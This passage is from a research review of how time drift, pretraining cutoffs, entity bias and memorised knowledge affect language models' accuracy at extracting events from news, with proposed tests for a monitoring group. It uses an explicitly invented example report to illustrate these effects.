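The two test sets differ in one respect besides their date. Of the 231 files in the old set, 71 contain sports results and betting odds, and these files hold more than half of the set's personal names. Removing these files did not affect the models' results, so they don't explain the gaps.

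### Drift or an overused test

Liu and Ritter considered two explanations for the losses. One was adaptive overfitting. Developers had spent two decades keeping whatever scored best on the same test articles, so they might have produced systems that worked well only on those articles. The other was temporal drift, meaning that the news had come to differ from the text the models had learned from.

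Liu and Ritter fitted a line through the models' scores and found that each extra point on the 1996 articles went with 2.7 extra points on the 2020 articles. If overuse of the 1996 test had inflated the scores, each extra point on it should have gone with less than one extra point on the 2020 articles.

They also shuffled the old collection and drew new training and test sets from it. A model that suited only the original test articles should do worse on other articles from the same period, but almost all the models did better. BiLSTM-CRF rose from 91.0 to 93.3. A random split of news tends to raise scores, which weakens this check, but leakage between the training and test sets would have had to add about 20 points to hide a loss as large as BiLSTM-CRF's on the 2020 articles.

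The most direct evidence for drift comes from changing the pretraining text. Flair and ELMo, two older language models, had learned from news of roughly 2007 to 2011. Liu and Ritter trained new versions on news from 2016 to 2019. The tagger built on ELMo improved from 87.1 to 90.8 on the 2020 articles and barely changed on the 1996 ones (92.4 to 92.1). Flair's gap between the 1996 and 2020 articles also narrowed, from 5.2 points to 2.5, but more than half of the narrowing came from a lower score on the 1996 articles. Researchers who report only the gap could mistake such a decline for progress, so they should always report both scores.

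Liu and Ritter conclude that drift caused most of the deterioration. The evidence is good for the older models, but the age of the pretraining text mattered much less for RoBERTa, a stronger model. After extra training on news from a single year, its F1 on the 2020 articles was between 92.7 and 93.3, whichever year from 2007 to 2019 they used. RoBERTa had already learned from text up to about 2019, which may have hidden part of the effect. Size also helped. The smallest version of another model, T5, lost 2.6 points between the two test sets, while a version 50 times larger gained 0.6.

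These results are encouraging for a group with old labels. However, a codebook's definition of an attack on civilians may change over the years, unlike the meanings of "person" and "place", which were the same in 1996 and 2020.

### Deterioration and adaptation

*Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (Agarwal and Nenkova, 2021) distinguishes two effects that earlier studies often conflated. The first is deterioration, where the same trained model scores lower on later tests. The second is adaptation, where a model trained on newer examples scores higher on a given test than one trained on older examples.

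They measured both by training a model on each year's data and testing it on every later year. The table shows F1 for RoBERTa on name tagging, with 2,000 tweets per year.

| Test year | Trained on 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 67.5 | | | | |
| 2016 | 69.4 | 72.0 | | | |
| 2017 | 68.3 | 70.5 | 70.3 | | |
| 2018 | 67.8 | 68.3 | 69.3 | 68.6 | |
| 2019 | 77.8 | 78.3 | 78.9 | 78.3 | 80.0 |

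Each column gives one model's scores on tweets from successive years, so falling scores would mean deterioration. Each row gives different models' scores on the same tweets, and rising scores there mean that training on newer tweets helps. The score of the model trained on 2014 tweets rose from 67.5 on 2015 tweets to 77.8 on 2019 tweets. Training on 2018 tweets instead raised the 2019 score by another 2.2 points.

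To summarise such a table, let $M_i^j$ be the score on year *j* after training on year *i*. The average change over time, *D*, compares each later score with the same model's first one. The average benefit of newer examples, *A*, compares each score with that of the model trained on 2014 data:

$$D = \text{mean}\left(M_i^j - M_i^{i+1}\right) \qquad A = \text{mean}\left(M_i^j - M_{2014}^j\right)$$

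A negative *D* means deterioration. Here *D* is +3.2 and *A*, which measures adaptation, is +1.4, but the 2019 tweets were much easier than the rest. Without them, *D* falls to −0.5 and *A* rises only to +1.6. A single unusual year can therefore reverse a finding about deterioration. It affects adaptation much less, because all models in the same row are tested on the same tweets.

Twitter also raised its length limit in late 2017, and later tweets were longer and contained more names. News sites change in similar ways, for example when a newspaper moves from short reports to live blogs.

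Agarwal and Nenkova repeated the experiment on three other tasks: restoring capital letters in New York Times sentences, recognising negative Amazon reviews, and sorting New York Times articles into sections such as business or sports. The table shows RoBERTa's F1 when trained on the oldest or the newest available data.

| Task and years | Oldest training data, next period | Oldest training data, last period | Newest training data, last period |
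|---|---|---|---|
| Names in tweets, 2014–2019 | 67.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 |
| Capital letters, 1987–2004 | 97.5 | 94.4 | 95.6 |
| Negative reviews, 2001–2018 | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 |
| Newspaper sections, 1987–2004 | 84.2 | 78.2 | 86.6 |

Newer examples helped on all four tasks, but performance clearly deteriorated only on identifying an article's newspaper section. This task is probably the closest of the four to choosing an event type, because both depend on what an article is about. The subjects in the news change faster than the way people write names.

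Much of the stability came from pretraining. The F1 score of a name tagger without pretraining fell from 21.8 on the first test year to 10.1 on the last.

Many earlier studies varied the age of the training data but used only a single, late test set. This design can show that newer examples would help, but not that the old system has become worse. For example, adding examples from 2025 could raise the monitoring group's accuracy on 2026 articles from 0.90 to 0.93 even if its old system also scored 0.90 on earlier articles.

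### Why worse prediction need not mean worse extraction

Language models get worse at predicting text the further it is in time from their training data. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained two models of the same size on equal amounts of news. One had articles only up to September 2017, and the other also had some from 2018 and 2019. Both then predicted the same test articles from 2018 and 2019, word by word.

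The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On the larger of two news collections, the outdated model's perplexity was 21.3, which was 16% higher than the other model's 18.4. On the smaller collection, it was 6% higher. The difference grew with each month after the outdated model's training data ended, and it was largest for names and numbers. A model 60% larger became outdated just as quickly.

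An extraction system has to get names and numbers right, but it doesn't have to predict them from nothing, because they are in the article. Lazaridou and colleagues looked at 287 words that had recently become common, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning in England. The outdated model's perplexity on these words was 695 at their first mention in an article. At the second mention, it was 76 if the model could still see the first and copy the word from there, and 2,719 if it couldn't.

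They then tested the difference directly with 10,000 questions about news articles from 2009. When given the article, a model trained on news up to the end of 2008 and one trained up to the end of 2009 both scored an F1 of 0.47. Models also answered questions, without an article, about who held government posts in 2019. Their accuracy on these was substantially lower the earlier their training data ended.

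The test with articles covers a gap of only one year, and 0.47 is a low score, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed. It also involves answers that a model can copy from the text. In the invented Dorvale report, a model can copy the town and the seven deaths, but it has to choose the event type from a list and link a militia's new nickname to its entry in a database. Accuracy on these last two fields is more likely to fall when a model is out of date.

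### Large models on events after their cutoff

The models in these studies are far smaller than current ones. No one appears to have published a test of how well current models extract events or names from news dated before and after their training cutoffs. LEMONADE covers little more than a year, and Iqbal and colleagues varied the kind of text and the wording but not the year. The closest recent evidence comes from question answering.

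In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) asked models 1,827 questions about events before the models' cutoffs (January 2020 to April 2024) and 1,802 about events after them (November 2024 to April 2026). Each question came with a short passage containing the answer. Under one prompt, the model could use both the passage and its own knowledge. Under a second, it had to check whether the passage was reliable, then answer from it or decline. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

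| Model | Both sources, older events | Both sources, newer events | Checked passage, older events | Checked passage, newer events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.4 | 82.7 | 55.9 | 63.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 82.9 | 82.0 | 65.0 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.2 | 86.6 | 65.8 | 82.4 |
| o4-mini | 85.8 | 86.2 | 64.2 | 83.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 92.3 | 86.9 | 62.5 | 78.0 |

With the first prompt, only GPT-5.1 was clearly less accurate on newer events, by 5.4 points. It also had the highest accuracy on questions about older events when given no passage, at 78%, so some of its advantage on older events may come from memory. With the second prompt, GPT-5.1 was 15.5 points more accurate on newer events. Almost all the answers it got right with the first prompt but not the second became refusals. Tests for a loss of accuracy over time should therefore use the exact prompt that will be used in practice.

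Gemini 3 Flash wrote all the passages in a common news style, so the test covers new facts and names but not changes in how newspapers report them. The two sets of questions may also differ in difficulty.

Wei, Min and colleagues (2026), in *EPIQAL*, tested models on multiple-choice questions about real research articles on neglected tropical diseases. After using questions from about 500 articles, they built new questions in the same way from 96 articles published in March 2026. Thirteen of the 14 models in this comparison had come out before then. The table gives the average share of questions that the 14 models answered exactly right, calculated from their individual scores. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the models ranked in the same order both times.

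| Type of question | Original articles | March 2026 articles | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stated in the article | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Inferences from several findings | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Conclusions, with the discussion section removed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.96 |

The averages show no overall loss of accuracy. A high rank correlation alone could not show this, since every model could drop by ten points without changing places. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.78 to 0.71 on stated facts and Qwen3-8B rose from 0.81 to 0.86, but with fewer than 100 new questions of each type, changes of this size could easily be due to chance.

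The questions about stated facts are the most relevant to extraction. The results on these questions suggest that models can find facts in documents newer than their training data about as well as in older ones, and that a model chosen on older documents will probably still be a good choice for newer ones. But picking from about three options is easier than filling in a blank field. The articles also came from one journal with a consistent layout, and none of the questions required a model to apply a codebook or recognise a new armed group.

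Another reason not to expect a drop in accuracy is that the models relied little on memory. Without the article, they averaged only 0.12 on the questions about stated facts. Famous attacks and disasters are different, because a model may be able to give the death toll without the report.

Pretraining on newer text may help a model with events that happened after that text was written. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) gave six small models extra training on more recent text, then asked them questions from pages that appeared after that text. Macro-F1 rose for five of the six models, and the average gain across all six was 0.028. This was not an extraction test, and the benefit could well be smaller for a group that always gives the model the article.

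### What changes between years

New names are the most obvious change, but old words can also become names. *Mitigating Temporal-Drift* (Chen, Neves and Solorio, 2021) gives the example of "Us", a pronoun that became the title of a 2019 horror film. A militia that calls itself "the Harvest" would cause the same trouble in a report from a farming region. Copying a new name is easier than matching it to a database, and in LEMONADE the best fine-tuned model did very badly at linking participants to database entries when they were absent from its training data.

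The monitoring group can look for new names by comparing how often each word or phrase occurs in recent and past articles. Chen and colleagues use the score

$$\text{trend} = \frac{f_{\text{recent}} - f_{\text{past}}}{f_{\text{past}} + k}$$

where *f* is the number of occurrences and *k* is a small constant, which they set to 0.1. In two equally large samples, a name that appears 12 times in 2026 and never before scores 120. A common word that goes from 850 to 900 scores 0.06. Training on tweets full of high-scoring phrases, instead of the same number of random tweets, raised F1 by 2.7 to 5.7 points for three name taggers. The selected tweets contained 77% more names, however, so part of the benefit probably came from having more names to learn from. The group could use the score to update its list of armed groups, but should still choose its test articles at random.

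New kinds of event are harder to spot. Suppose a criminal gang starts dropping explosives from drones, but the codebook was written when only armies carried out air strikes. A model may choose "air strike" because of the method or "attack on civilians" because of the victims, and human coders may also disagree on the label. The group should let coders mark an article "no label fits" and count how often they do so each year. Familiar events can also become more or less common. After a ceasefire, for example, there may be fewer battles and more protests, which changes the label mix and therefore F1.

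Sometimes the codebook changes. If the group decided in 2022 that a threatened hunger strike counts as a protest, a model that follows the new rule will look wrong on articles with older labels. Liu and Ritter's method of mixing old articles in with new ones takes little work and can check for this. The group could mix in 100 articles from 2015–2019 and have its current coders label the whole batch without knowing which articles are old. If their labels for the old articles often differ from the originals, the group should relabel the whole old test set before comparing years.

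Later corrections can also distort the comparison. A database may hold the final death toll for a 2017 attack but only the first estimate for one last week. If the group takes its gold labels from that database, a model that correctly copies the early toll from each report will be marked wrong more often on the older articles. The newer articles would then look easier, which could hide a real loss of accuracy on them. This is another reason to base the labels on the text of each article.

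Some fields also contain more label errors than others. Semnani and colleagues report that the ACLED review found almost no wrong event types, but 32 events with a missing participant and 12 with an inaccurate location. The group should therefore check a sample of labels from each year before drawing strong conclusions from a small change in accuracy on participants.

### Adding a middle period

If accuracy differs between articles from 2015–2019 and articles from 2026, the cause could be the age of the group's examples, the model's cutoff, or both. The group can partly separate these effects by adding articles from 2022, which are newer than its examples but older than its model's cutoff. It should use the same English national papers and the same months in each period, and label all the articles with the current codebook.

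Suppose accuracy is 0.90 on articles from 2015–2019, 0.84 on those from 2022 and 0.83 on those from 2026. Most of the drop then occurs before the model's training cutoff, so not knowing about recent events is unlikely to be the main cause. The examples may be out of date, or news from 2022 onwards may be harder to code.

To find out whether the old examples are lowering accuracy, the group can run the model on the 2026 articles twice, once with those examples and once with the same number from 2025. If accuracy rises from 0.83 to 0.89 with the newer examples, replacing the old ones recovers most of the loss. If it stays at 0.83, the group should look for the cause in the articles and the codebook.

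## How a model's prior knowledge changes what it extracts

A model can score higher on one set of articles than on another, even if it is equally good at extracting facts from the text of both, because its training data contained more about the events in the first set. Suppose the monitoring group's articles from 2015–2019 include several notorious massacres, while those from 2026 describe clashes that happened after the model's training cutoff. The model could draw on its training data for some of the answers about the massacres but almost none about the clashes, which would explain part of the gap in scores between the two periods.

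### Four routes from memory to the record

Prior knowledge can reach a record in four ways. The examples use the invented Dorvale report, in which gunmen killed seven traders.

| What the model learned in training | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| The test article or its gold labels | The model saw the report together with the coders' answers | Raises it, even where the coders made mistakes |
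| The event, from other coverage | Another paper also reported the attack on Dorvale's market | Raises it if the two papers agree, and may lower it if they don't |
| The usual role of a name | Most articles about the Kesh Liberation Front describe its attacks | Raises it for typical events and lowers it for unusual ones |
| The ordinary meaning of a label | People often call a rally in support of a leader a protest | Raises it if the codebook agrees and lowers it if not |

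Only a memorised article or label counts as contamination. Halterman and Keith believe their three collections of political texts are mostly absent from models' pretraining data. That would rule out memorised labels, but a model could still know about a bombing in Pakistan from ordinary news coverage, and would still have learned what people usually mean by "riot".

### A simple model of the score

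Let *r* be the chance that the model reads a field correctly. Let *o* be the chance that memory then overrides the correct reading with a wrong answer, and *k* the chance that memory supplies the right answer when the reading fails. The expected score is

$$S = r(1 - o) + (1 - r)k$$

The first term counts the correct readings that survive, and the second counts the failed readings that memory rescues.

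| Event | *r* | *o* | *k* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known, and memory agrees with the article | 0.85 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| New | 0.85 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| Known, but memory contradicts the article | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.77 |

The model's ability to extract facts from the text is the same in all three rows. But a developer who tested it on events covered in its training data would see accuracy fall by eight points on new ones, and might wrongly blame the language or the outlet. If the original test set instead contained many articles that contradict what the model learned in training, accuracy would rise on new events.

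If a model would read a fraction *r* of the facts correctly without relying on memory, memory can raise its score by at most 1 − *r* but lower it by as much as *r*. As models read better, the possible gain therefore shrinks and the possible loss grows. For a model with *r* = 0.98, remembering 60% of the answers raises the score by only 1.2 points, while replacing 10% of its correct readings with wrong memories lowers it by 9.8.

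The formula treats *r* as the same for every event, though reports of famous events may also be longer and clearer. A single score also isn't enough to estimate the formula's three unknowns. That takes tests that change or withhold the article, such as a comparison of real documents with invented ones.

### When the article and the memory are both right

An answer that a model recalls from training can be true and still be an extraction error. Suppose a newspaper reports seven deaths on the morning after an attack, and two of the wounded die the following week. A model trained on later coverage may answer "9" when given the first report, which is the correct final toll but not the number in the article.

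A model may give the final toll it remembers from training instead of the one in the article. This lowers its score if the gold labels come from the article, but raises it if they come from a database that stores final tolls.

Scoring answers against a database of final death tolls can also make accuracy appear to fall after the training cutoff. For an older attack, the model may output the final toll from its training data, but for a recent one it can only copy the early figure in the article. Labelling each article from its own text avoids this problem, and storing the article's date with the death toll shows when the figure was reported.

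### Names that suggest an answer

In the invented Dorvale record, the model named the Kesh Liberation Front as the attacker, although the article said only that the group denied involvement. This error could come from misreading the article or from training on many articles in which the same group was the attacker.

Researchers call this second cause entity bias. They have studied it mostly in relation extraction, where a system reads a sentence with two marked names and chooses the relation between them from a list. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5 the sentence "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99" and asked whether it described Gates as a founder or a visitor. The model chose "founder", which is true of Gates but not what the sentence describes.

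A year earlier, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Should We Rely on Entity Mentions for Relation Extraction?*, had drawn the problem as a causal graph:

$$X \rightarrow E, \qquad X \rightarrow Y, \qquad E \rightarrow Y$$

The sentence *X* determines the names *E*, and both affect the predicted relation *Y*. Entity bias comes from the direct effect of *E* on *Y*. To measure it, the researchers masked every word except the two names and ran the model again to see what it would predict from the names alone.

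One example concerns a woman named Bibi who refused demands to convert to Islam. The correct label was "no relation", but the model gave her religion as Islam. It gave the same answer when given only the words "Bibi" and "Islam".

For three relations (job title, employer and origin), the names alone produced the same answer as the full sentence in more than half of the test cases. This figure overstates the harm because names also carry legitimate information. In the job-title relation, for example, one of the two marked phrases is the title itself.

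The 2022 method then subtracts the unwanted influence:

$$s_{\text{corrected}} = s_{\text{full}} - w_1\, s_{\text{names}} - w_2\, s_{\text{blank}}$$

Here $s_{\text{full}}$ contains the model's score for each relation given the full sentence, $s_{\text{names}}$ contains the scores given only the names, and $s_{\text{blank}}$ contains the scores with everything masked, which show the labels the model prefers regardless of input. The researchers chose the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ using separate validation data.

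On TACRED, a standard collection for this task, the correction, which subtracts the answer a model gives from the names alone, raised the macro-F1 of a model called LUKE from 58.8 to 61.7. On sentences whose names pointed to the wrong relation, the score rose from 51.9 to 69.3. The second gain is larger partly because the researchers kept only sentences for which the names-only answer was wrong, and the correction subtracts that answer.

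The 2023 study instead tested models by replacing the names in the sentences. The F1 of a fine-tuned RoBERTa model fell from 71.1 with the original names to 62.3 with new ones. The 2022 correction didn't help, with scores of 71.3 and 61.2. Hiding the names almost closed the gap, but only by lowering the score on the original sentences to 61.4. The most successful method blended each name with similar ones during training, so that the model learned what they had in common. It scored 70.8 with the original names and 68.0 with new ones.

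These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are much smaller or older than current ones. *A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction* (Mensah, Kochkina and colleagues, 2025) is the most recent work in this line. Its method adds noise to the model's internal representation of each name and learns how much to add. More noise makes the model depend less on the name and more on the rest of the sentence. The table shows micro-F1 for a large version of LUKE.

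| Type of text | Standard, original names | Standard, new names | With noise, original names | With noise, new names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 71.1 | 63.8 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| Financial | 75.0 | 73.4 | 75.4 | 74.8 |
| Biomedical | 56.9 | 51.8 | 61.2 | 58.7 |

Changing the names lowered the standard model's score by 7.3 points on general text but only 1.6 on financial text, so a group can't assume that entity bias measured on one kind of text applies to another. The method reduced the drop on all three kinds of text. With RoBERTa on biomedical text, however, the drop grew from 9.8 to 10.5 points, even though the scores with the original and changed names both rose. Mensah and colleagues say that the method doesn't easily extend to large language models.

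A user who can only write prompts has another option. In the 2023 study, Wang and colleagues replaced each name with a placeholder and told GPT-3.5 that it could stand for any of several similar names, such as Bill Gates, Jeff Bezos or Steve Jobs. They measured the effect with the memorisation ratio:

$$MR = \frac{P_o}{P_o + P_s}$$

Here $P_o$ is how often the model gives its original, remembered answer, and $P_s$ is how often it switches to the correct answer in the new text. When the prompt had no task instructions, the placeholders lowered this ratio by 17.6 points compared with the best alternative prompt. Leaving the placeholders undefined reduced the ratio to zero, but it also lowered F1 from 71.8 to 37.9, because the model had no information about what kind of thing each placeholder stood for.

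The monitoring group could therefore replace "Kesh Liberation Front" with "Armed Group A" and restore the name afterwards. This hides the group's reputation from the model but still shows that it is an armed group. But placeholders such as "soldiers" and "rebels" would still let the model favour one kind of actor over another, the risk that Muki and Owolabi raised about West Africa.

### How far a text can move the answer

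A memorisation ratio describes a whole test set, but a model may rely on prior knowledge more for some names than for others. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that reads "Harry hugged Voldemort" and has to rate how friendly the two characters are. Most of what the model learned about them in training describes them as enemies. If the sentence is instead about two unknown people called Susie and Alia, the model has little to go on except the hug.

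Their persuasion score measures how much a context *c* changes the probabilities that the model gives to possible answers *a* when asked a question *q*:

$$\psi(c, q) = \sum_a p(a \mid c, q) \,\ln \frac{p(a \mid c, q)}{p(a \mid q)}$$

Suppose a model is asked who attacked a market, and assigns a probability of 0.9 to a notorious rebel group and 0.1 to soldiers. After it reads a sentence blaming the soldiers, the probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2. The persuasion score is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.04. If the rebel group were unknown, the probabilities might start at 0.5 each and move to 0.05 and 0.95, for a score of 0.49.

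The susceptibility score is the average persuasion score over many contexts:

$$\chi(q) = \sum_c p(c)\,\psi(c, q)$$

It measures how easily texts in general can change the model's answer about that name.

Neither score measures accuracy. A sentence that confirms what the model would have answered anyway has a persuasion score near zero, even if the model read it correctly. A high score means the answer changed a lot, but the new answer could still be wrong.

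Du and colleagues tested the open Pythia models on 122 topics, using 50 real names and 50 invented ones for each. In the model with 6.9 billion parameters, answers about real names were significantly less susceptible to context than answers about invented ones on 73 of the 122 topics with open questions, and on 61 with yes-or-no questions. The difference tended to grow with model size. However, susceptibility was only weakly correlated (−0.23) with how often a name and its answer appeared together in the training data.

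In another test, the text given to the model changed its answers less for pairs of well-known enemies than for pairs of friends. This could matter for news of peace talks, if a model keeps leaning towards "conflict" whatever the report contains. But the test used Pythia models, which are old and were not trained to follow instructions, so it provides little evidence of how strong the effect is in current systems.

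Newer evidence suggests that the danger depends on the field being extracted. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) took questions that a model answered consistently and gave it passages that agreed with or contradicted those answers. Contradictions made little difference when the model only had to copy a sentence from the passage. When it had to work out the answer from the passage, every model did worse on contradictory passages, even when told to use only the passage. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored about 31 points lower on implausible contradictions than on passages that agreed with its usual answers.

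That gap doesn't measure *o* directly, because memory also raises the score on passages that agree with it. If *r* were 0.85 and the model remembered every answer, it would score 1.00 on those passages. A score of 0.69 on passages that contradict its memory would then imply an *o* of about 0.19.

The implausible passages were also stranger than most news. One said that a witch's dance party had caused the grooves on a moon of Mars. Plausible passages can also strongly influence a model's answers. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to ignore the passage and answer from memory, a plausible contradiction lowered its accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7%, while an implausible one lowered it only to 71.8%.

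For the monitoring group, these results suggest that memory is less likely to interfere when the model can copy a fact from the text, such as a town or death toll, than when it has to infer one, such as an event type or attacker. A reliable fix inside the model may be hard to find. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes evidence that the same component can promote memory in one case and the text in another after a slight change in how the two conflict, so adjusting a single component may not work.

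### When a label name competes with its definition

A codebook can give a familiar word an unusual definition, and a model may keep using the ordinary one. Halterman and Keith tested this by adding an arbitrary exception to a codebook for political violence in Pakistan, under which a category did not apply if the document discussed an elephant. They also added a mention of elephants to the documents. A model passed only if it answered correctly in all four combinations of codebook (original or changed) and document (original or changed). Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both did poorly.

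Mistral made similar errors without any attempt to trick it. It placed a party's promise of more education funding in the "welfare" category, although the codebook excluded education from that category. It also labelled a protest report "rally" when that word appeared in the first sentence, even though the event met the definition of a demonstration.

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used a more direct test in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* They moved each definition to a different label, so that the definition of a march might appear under the name "rally". They counted how often Mistral 7B followed the new definition, kept the original label or did neither. The table shows percentages averaged over ten rearrangements, with 1,000 documents per collection.

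| Collection | Labels | Followed new definition | Kept original label | Gave another label | Expected match from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 8 | 10.8 | 55.8 | 32.4 | 12.5 |
| Violence in Pakistan | 12 | 12.9 | 20.9 | 65.3 | 8.3 |
| Party manifestos | 49 | 3.2 | 30.3 | 57.9 | 2.0 |

On US protests, the model followed the new definitions slightly less often than random guessing would have. On the other two collections, most of its labels matched neither the old definitions nor the new ones, so its errors may have come as much from the rearranged codebook as from the old meanings.

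Fine-tuning made models more likely to keep the original label even when given new definitions. The share of answers that did so rose by 4.6 to 29.4 points across all six combinations of two models and three collections. The share that followed the new definitions rose reliably in only one case, by 2.0 points. If a group fine-tunes a model on ACLED labels and later revises its codebook, the new prompt alone may not be enough to change the model's answers.

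In another test, He and colleagues replaced label names with neutral ones such as LABEL_1. Models that had the definitions scored a weighted F1 of 0.52 to 0.63, while models that had only labelled examples scored 0.15. The models apparently did use the definitions when the label names were uninformative, although some original names remained elsewhere in the prompts.

*Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) reports stronger adherence to definitions. Performance dropped significantly when the researchers swapped or corrupted the definitions, and the paper concludes that models rely heavily on them. In one example about how two sentences relate, the model always chose whichever label carried the definition of "neutral". This consistency is good evidence that the model followed the definition, whereas a drop in performance could also come from confusion. Swapped definitions may be easier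 to follow in a short list of sentence relations than in a long political codebook.

Real codebook revisions usually move a boundary, for example by deciding that a threatened hunger strike counts as a protest. Swapping labels, such as giving the definition of a riot to the label "assassination", is unrealistic and doesn't test how models handle such changes. Most of the models in these codebook tests also had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

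Labelled examples can help a model adopt a new codebook, provided their labels follow that codebook. Mishra and colleagues found that adding 20 similar labelled reports to Mistral's prompt raised its weighted F1 on the Pakistani data from 0.55 to 0.77. Much of the improvement from such examples came from their labels, since simply choosing the most common label among the nearest examples recovered 74% to 93% of it on the two collections with large gains. When the researchers changed the examples' labels to match the rearranged definitions, the models followed the new codebook much more often.

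If the monitoring group changes a definition, it should therefore relabel its examples. It can also choose less ambiguous names, such as "demonstration against a policy or person" instead of "protest".

### Well-known and neglected conflicts

English-language news covers some wars far more closely than others, and models probably know more about the wars it covers closely. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) compared the number of English-language articles with the number of ACLED events in 22 countries from 2020 to early 2026. Israel had 63.9 articles per event, about 220 times as many as Myanmar, which had 0.29. Of the seven active conflicts with the least coverage per event, six were in Myanmar and sub-Saharan Africa and one was in Yemen.

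If *k* is 0.6 for a heavily covered conflict and 0.05 for a neglected one, the formula predicts accuracy eight points higher for the first, even if the model reads both sets of articles equally well. A test on articles from Israel would then overstate accuracy on articles from Myanmar. Heavy coverage could also raise *o*, since a model must remember something about an event to override the article.

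Nemkova tested prediction rather than extraction, giving Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o only a country and a 30-day period and asking whether deaths would rise more than 30% above their recent level. On the held-out cases, Llama predicted such a rise for all 210 from the seven countries with the least coverage. GPT-4o predicted no such rise for any of the 120 from the four countries with the most coverage, so it missed all five real escalations. Both models seem to have based their answers on a country's general reputation.

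Thin coverage doesn't fully explain this pattern. Llama's precision and recall imply that it also answered yes in all 30 cases from Ukraine and all 30 from Israel, whose conflicts are among the most heavily reported in the world. Its answers may depend more on whether a country is known for war than on how much text about that country was in its training data.

A simple statistical model with no country names reached an F1 of 0.40, compared with 0.37 for Llama and 0.33 for GPT-4o. The statistical model had the advantage of recent data on deaths and events, while the language models had to guess from the country and date. But adding event counts for the previous three months to the prompts lowered the language models' scores to 0.25 and 0.17. They still had less information than the statistical model, because the counts didn't include deaths.

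Extraction studies should report results separately for countries with heavy and light coverage. Nemkova suggests dividing countries using cutoffs of two and ten articles per event. The monitoring group could make a similar comparison within one country, between well-known attacks and events that only one regional paper reported.

### Answers to unreadable articles

The clearest case of a model filling in a record with information that did not come from the text is from Colombia. In *Using LLMs to create analytical datasets*, Anderson, Benítez and colleagues (2025) started with 235,000 scanned Spanish-language newspaper articles about violence from 1992 to 2022. Software converted the scans to text, and GPT-4o mini summarized each article and answered 32 questions about it.

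The researchers checked 514 articles by hand. The model gave the right location in 98.6% of them and the right armed group in about 96%, but got the number of victims wrong in 10.3%. Many of these errors came from articles with several sets of victims. In one article, 14 people had died and 23 were injured, but the model reported 14 victims.

The scanning software produced unreadable text for four of the 514 articles, and the model answered the questions anyway. In the formula, *r* is zero for these articles, so any correct answer would have to come from memory or a lucky guess. Four cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but a rate of eight per thousand articles would add many invented events to a large database.

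Such records could be hard to spot, because the questions concerned violence in Colombia and one named the guerrilla group FARC, so a model could easily produce a typical-looking event. If the model guesses the best-known group too often, the data will overstate that group's share of the violence. But naming FARC improved accuracy on readable articles, because the model sometimes missed the group's involvement when asked only who the attacker was.

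Anderson and colleagues excluded articles shorter than 500 characters because the scanning software consistently failed on them, but a length limit won't catch a long page of garbled text. The monitoring group could test its system on such text by scrambling the words of 100 articles and counting how many records come back with anything filled in.

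## Tests that separate reading from recall

A model that fills in 90% of fields correctly may have read all the answers in the articles or remembered some of them from training. Researchers separate reading from recall by changing only the article, the model or the instructions.

| Test | What the monitoring group compares | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No-document test | Answers with and without the article | A few hours, no new labels |
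| Entity replacement | The same article with real and invented facts | Up to two hours per article |
| Articles dated after the cutoff | Older and newer articles | New labels for each new model |
| Two models with different cutoffs | Both models on articles from two periods | Labels for both periods |
| Date-limited models | Models trained on text up to different years | Little for small existing models, a great deal to train new ones |
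| Instruction to ignore later knowledge | The same prompt with and without an extra sentence | Almost nothing |

### Withholding the article

In a no-document test, the model gets enough information to identify an event but not the report about it. For each labelled article, the group could:

1. Give the model the date and town from the gold record and ask for the event type, attacker, target and number of deaths, with "unknown" as a permitted answer.
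2. Score the answers against the gold labels.
3. Ask about the same town on a date when nothing happened there, and score those answers against the same gold labels.

The third step measures how often the model guesses correctly. Suppose it names the right attacker for 38% of real events, and 21% of its answers about the false dates also match because one group carries out most attacks in the region. Then only about 17 of the 38 percentage points come from remembering particular events.

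The correction for guessing can be large. For *NeoQA*, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write questions about invented news events, so no model could recall the answers. GPT-4 Turbo answered a sample of these without any articles, choosing from four options. It scored 24.4% on questions about how long something took, which is no better than chance, but 53.6% on questions that combined two facts. The researchers found no obvious clues in the questions. They suspect that GPT-4 Turbo benefited from being related to GPT-4o, because the right answers used wording to which GPT-4 Turbo also assigns a high probability.

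Language models can answer many questions about real facts from memory. In *UnSeenTimeQA*, Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 questions such as which team an athlete played for in a given year. It answered 33% to 44% correctly without the relevant text, and 54% to 80% with it.

A no-document test shows what a model could recall, but not whether it uses that memory when it has the article. A low score doesn't rule out memory either, because a model that can't recall an event from the town and date alone may still recognise it when the article gives the victims' names.

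### Replacing names and numbers

Entity replacement keeps an article's structure but changes the facts that a model could remember. In a report of a real attack, for example, researchers would replace the town, armed group, date and death toll with invented ones. They would then update the gold labels and run the same prompt on both versions. If accuracy is lower on the altered version, familiarity with the real facts probably helped the model on the original.

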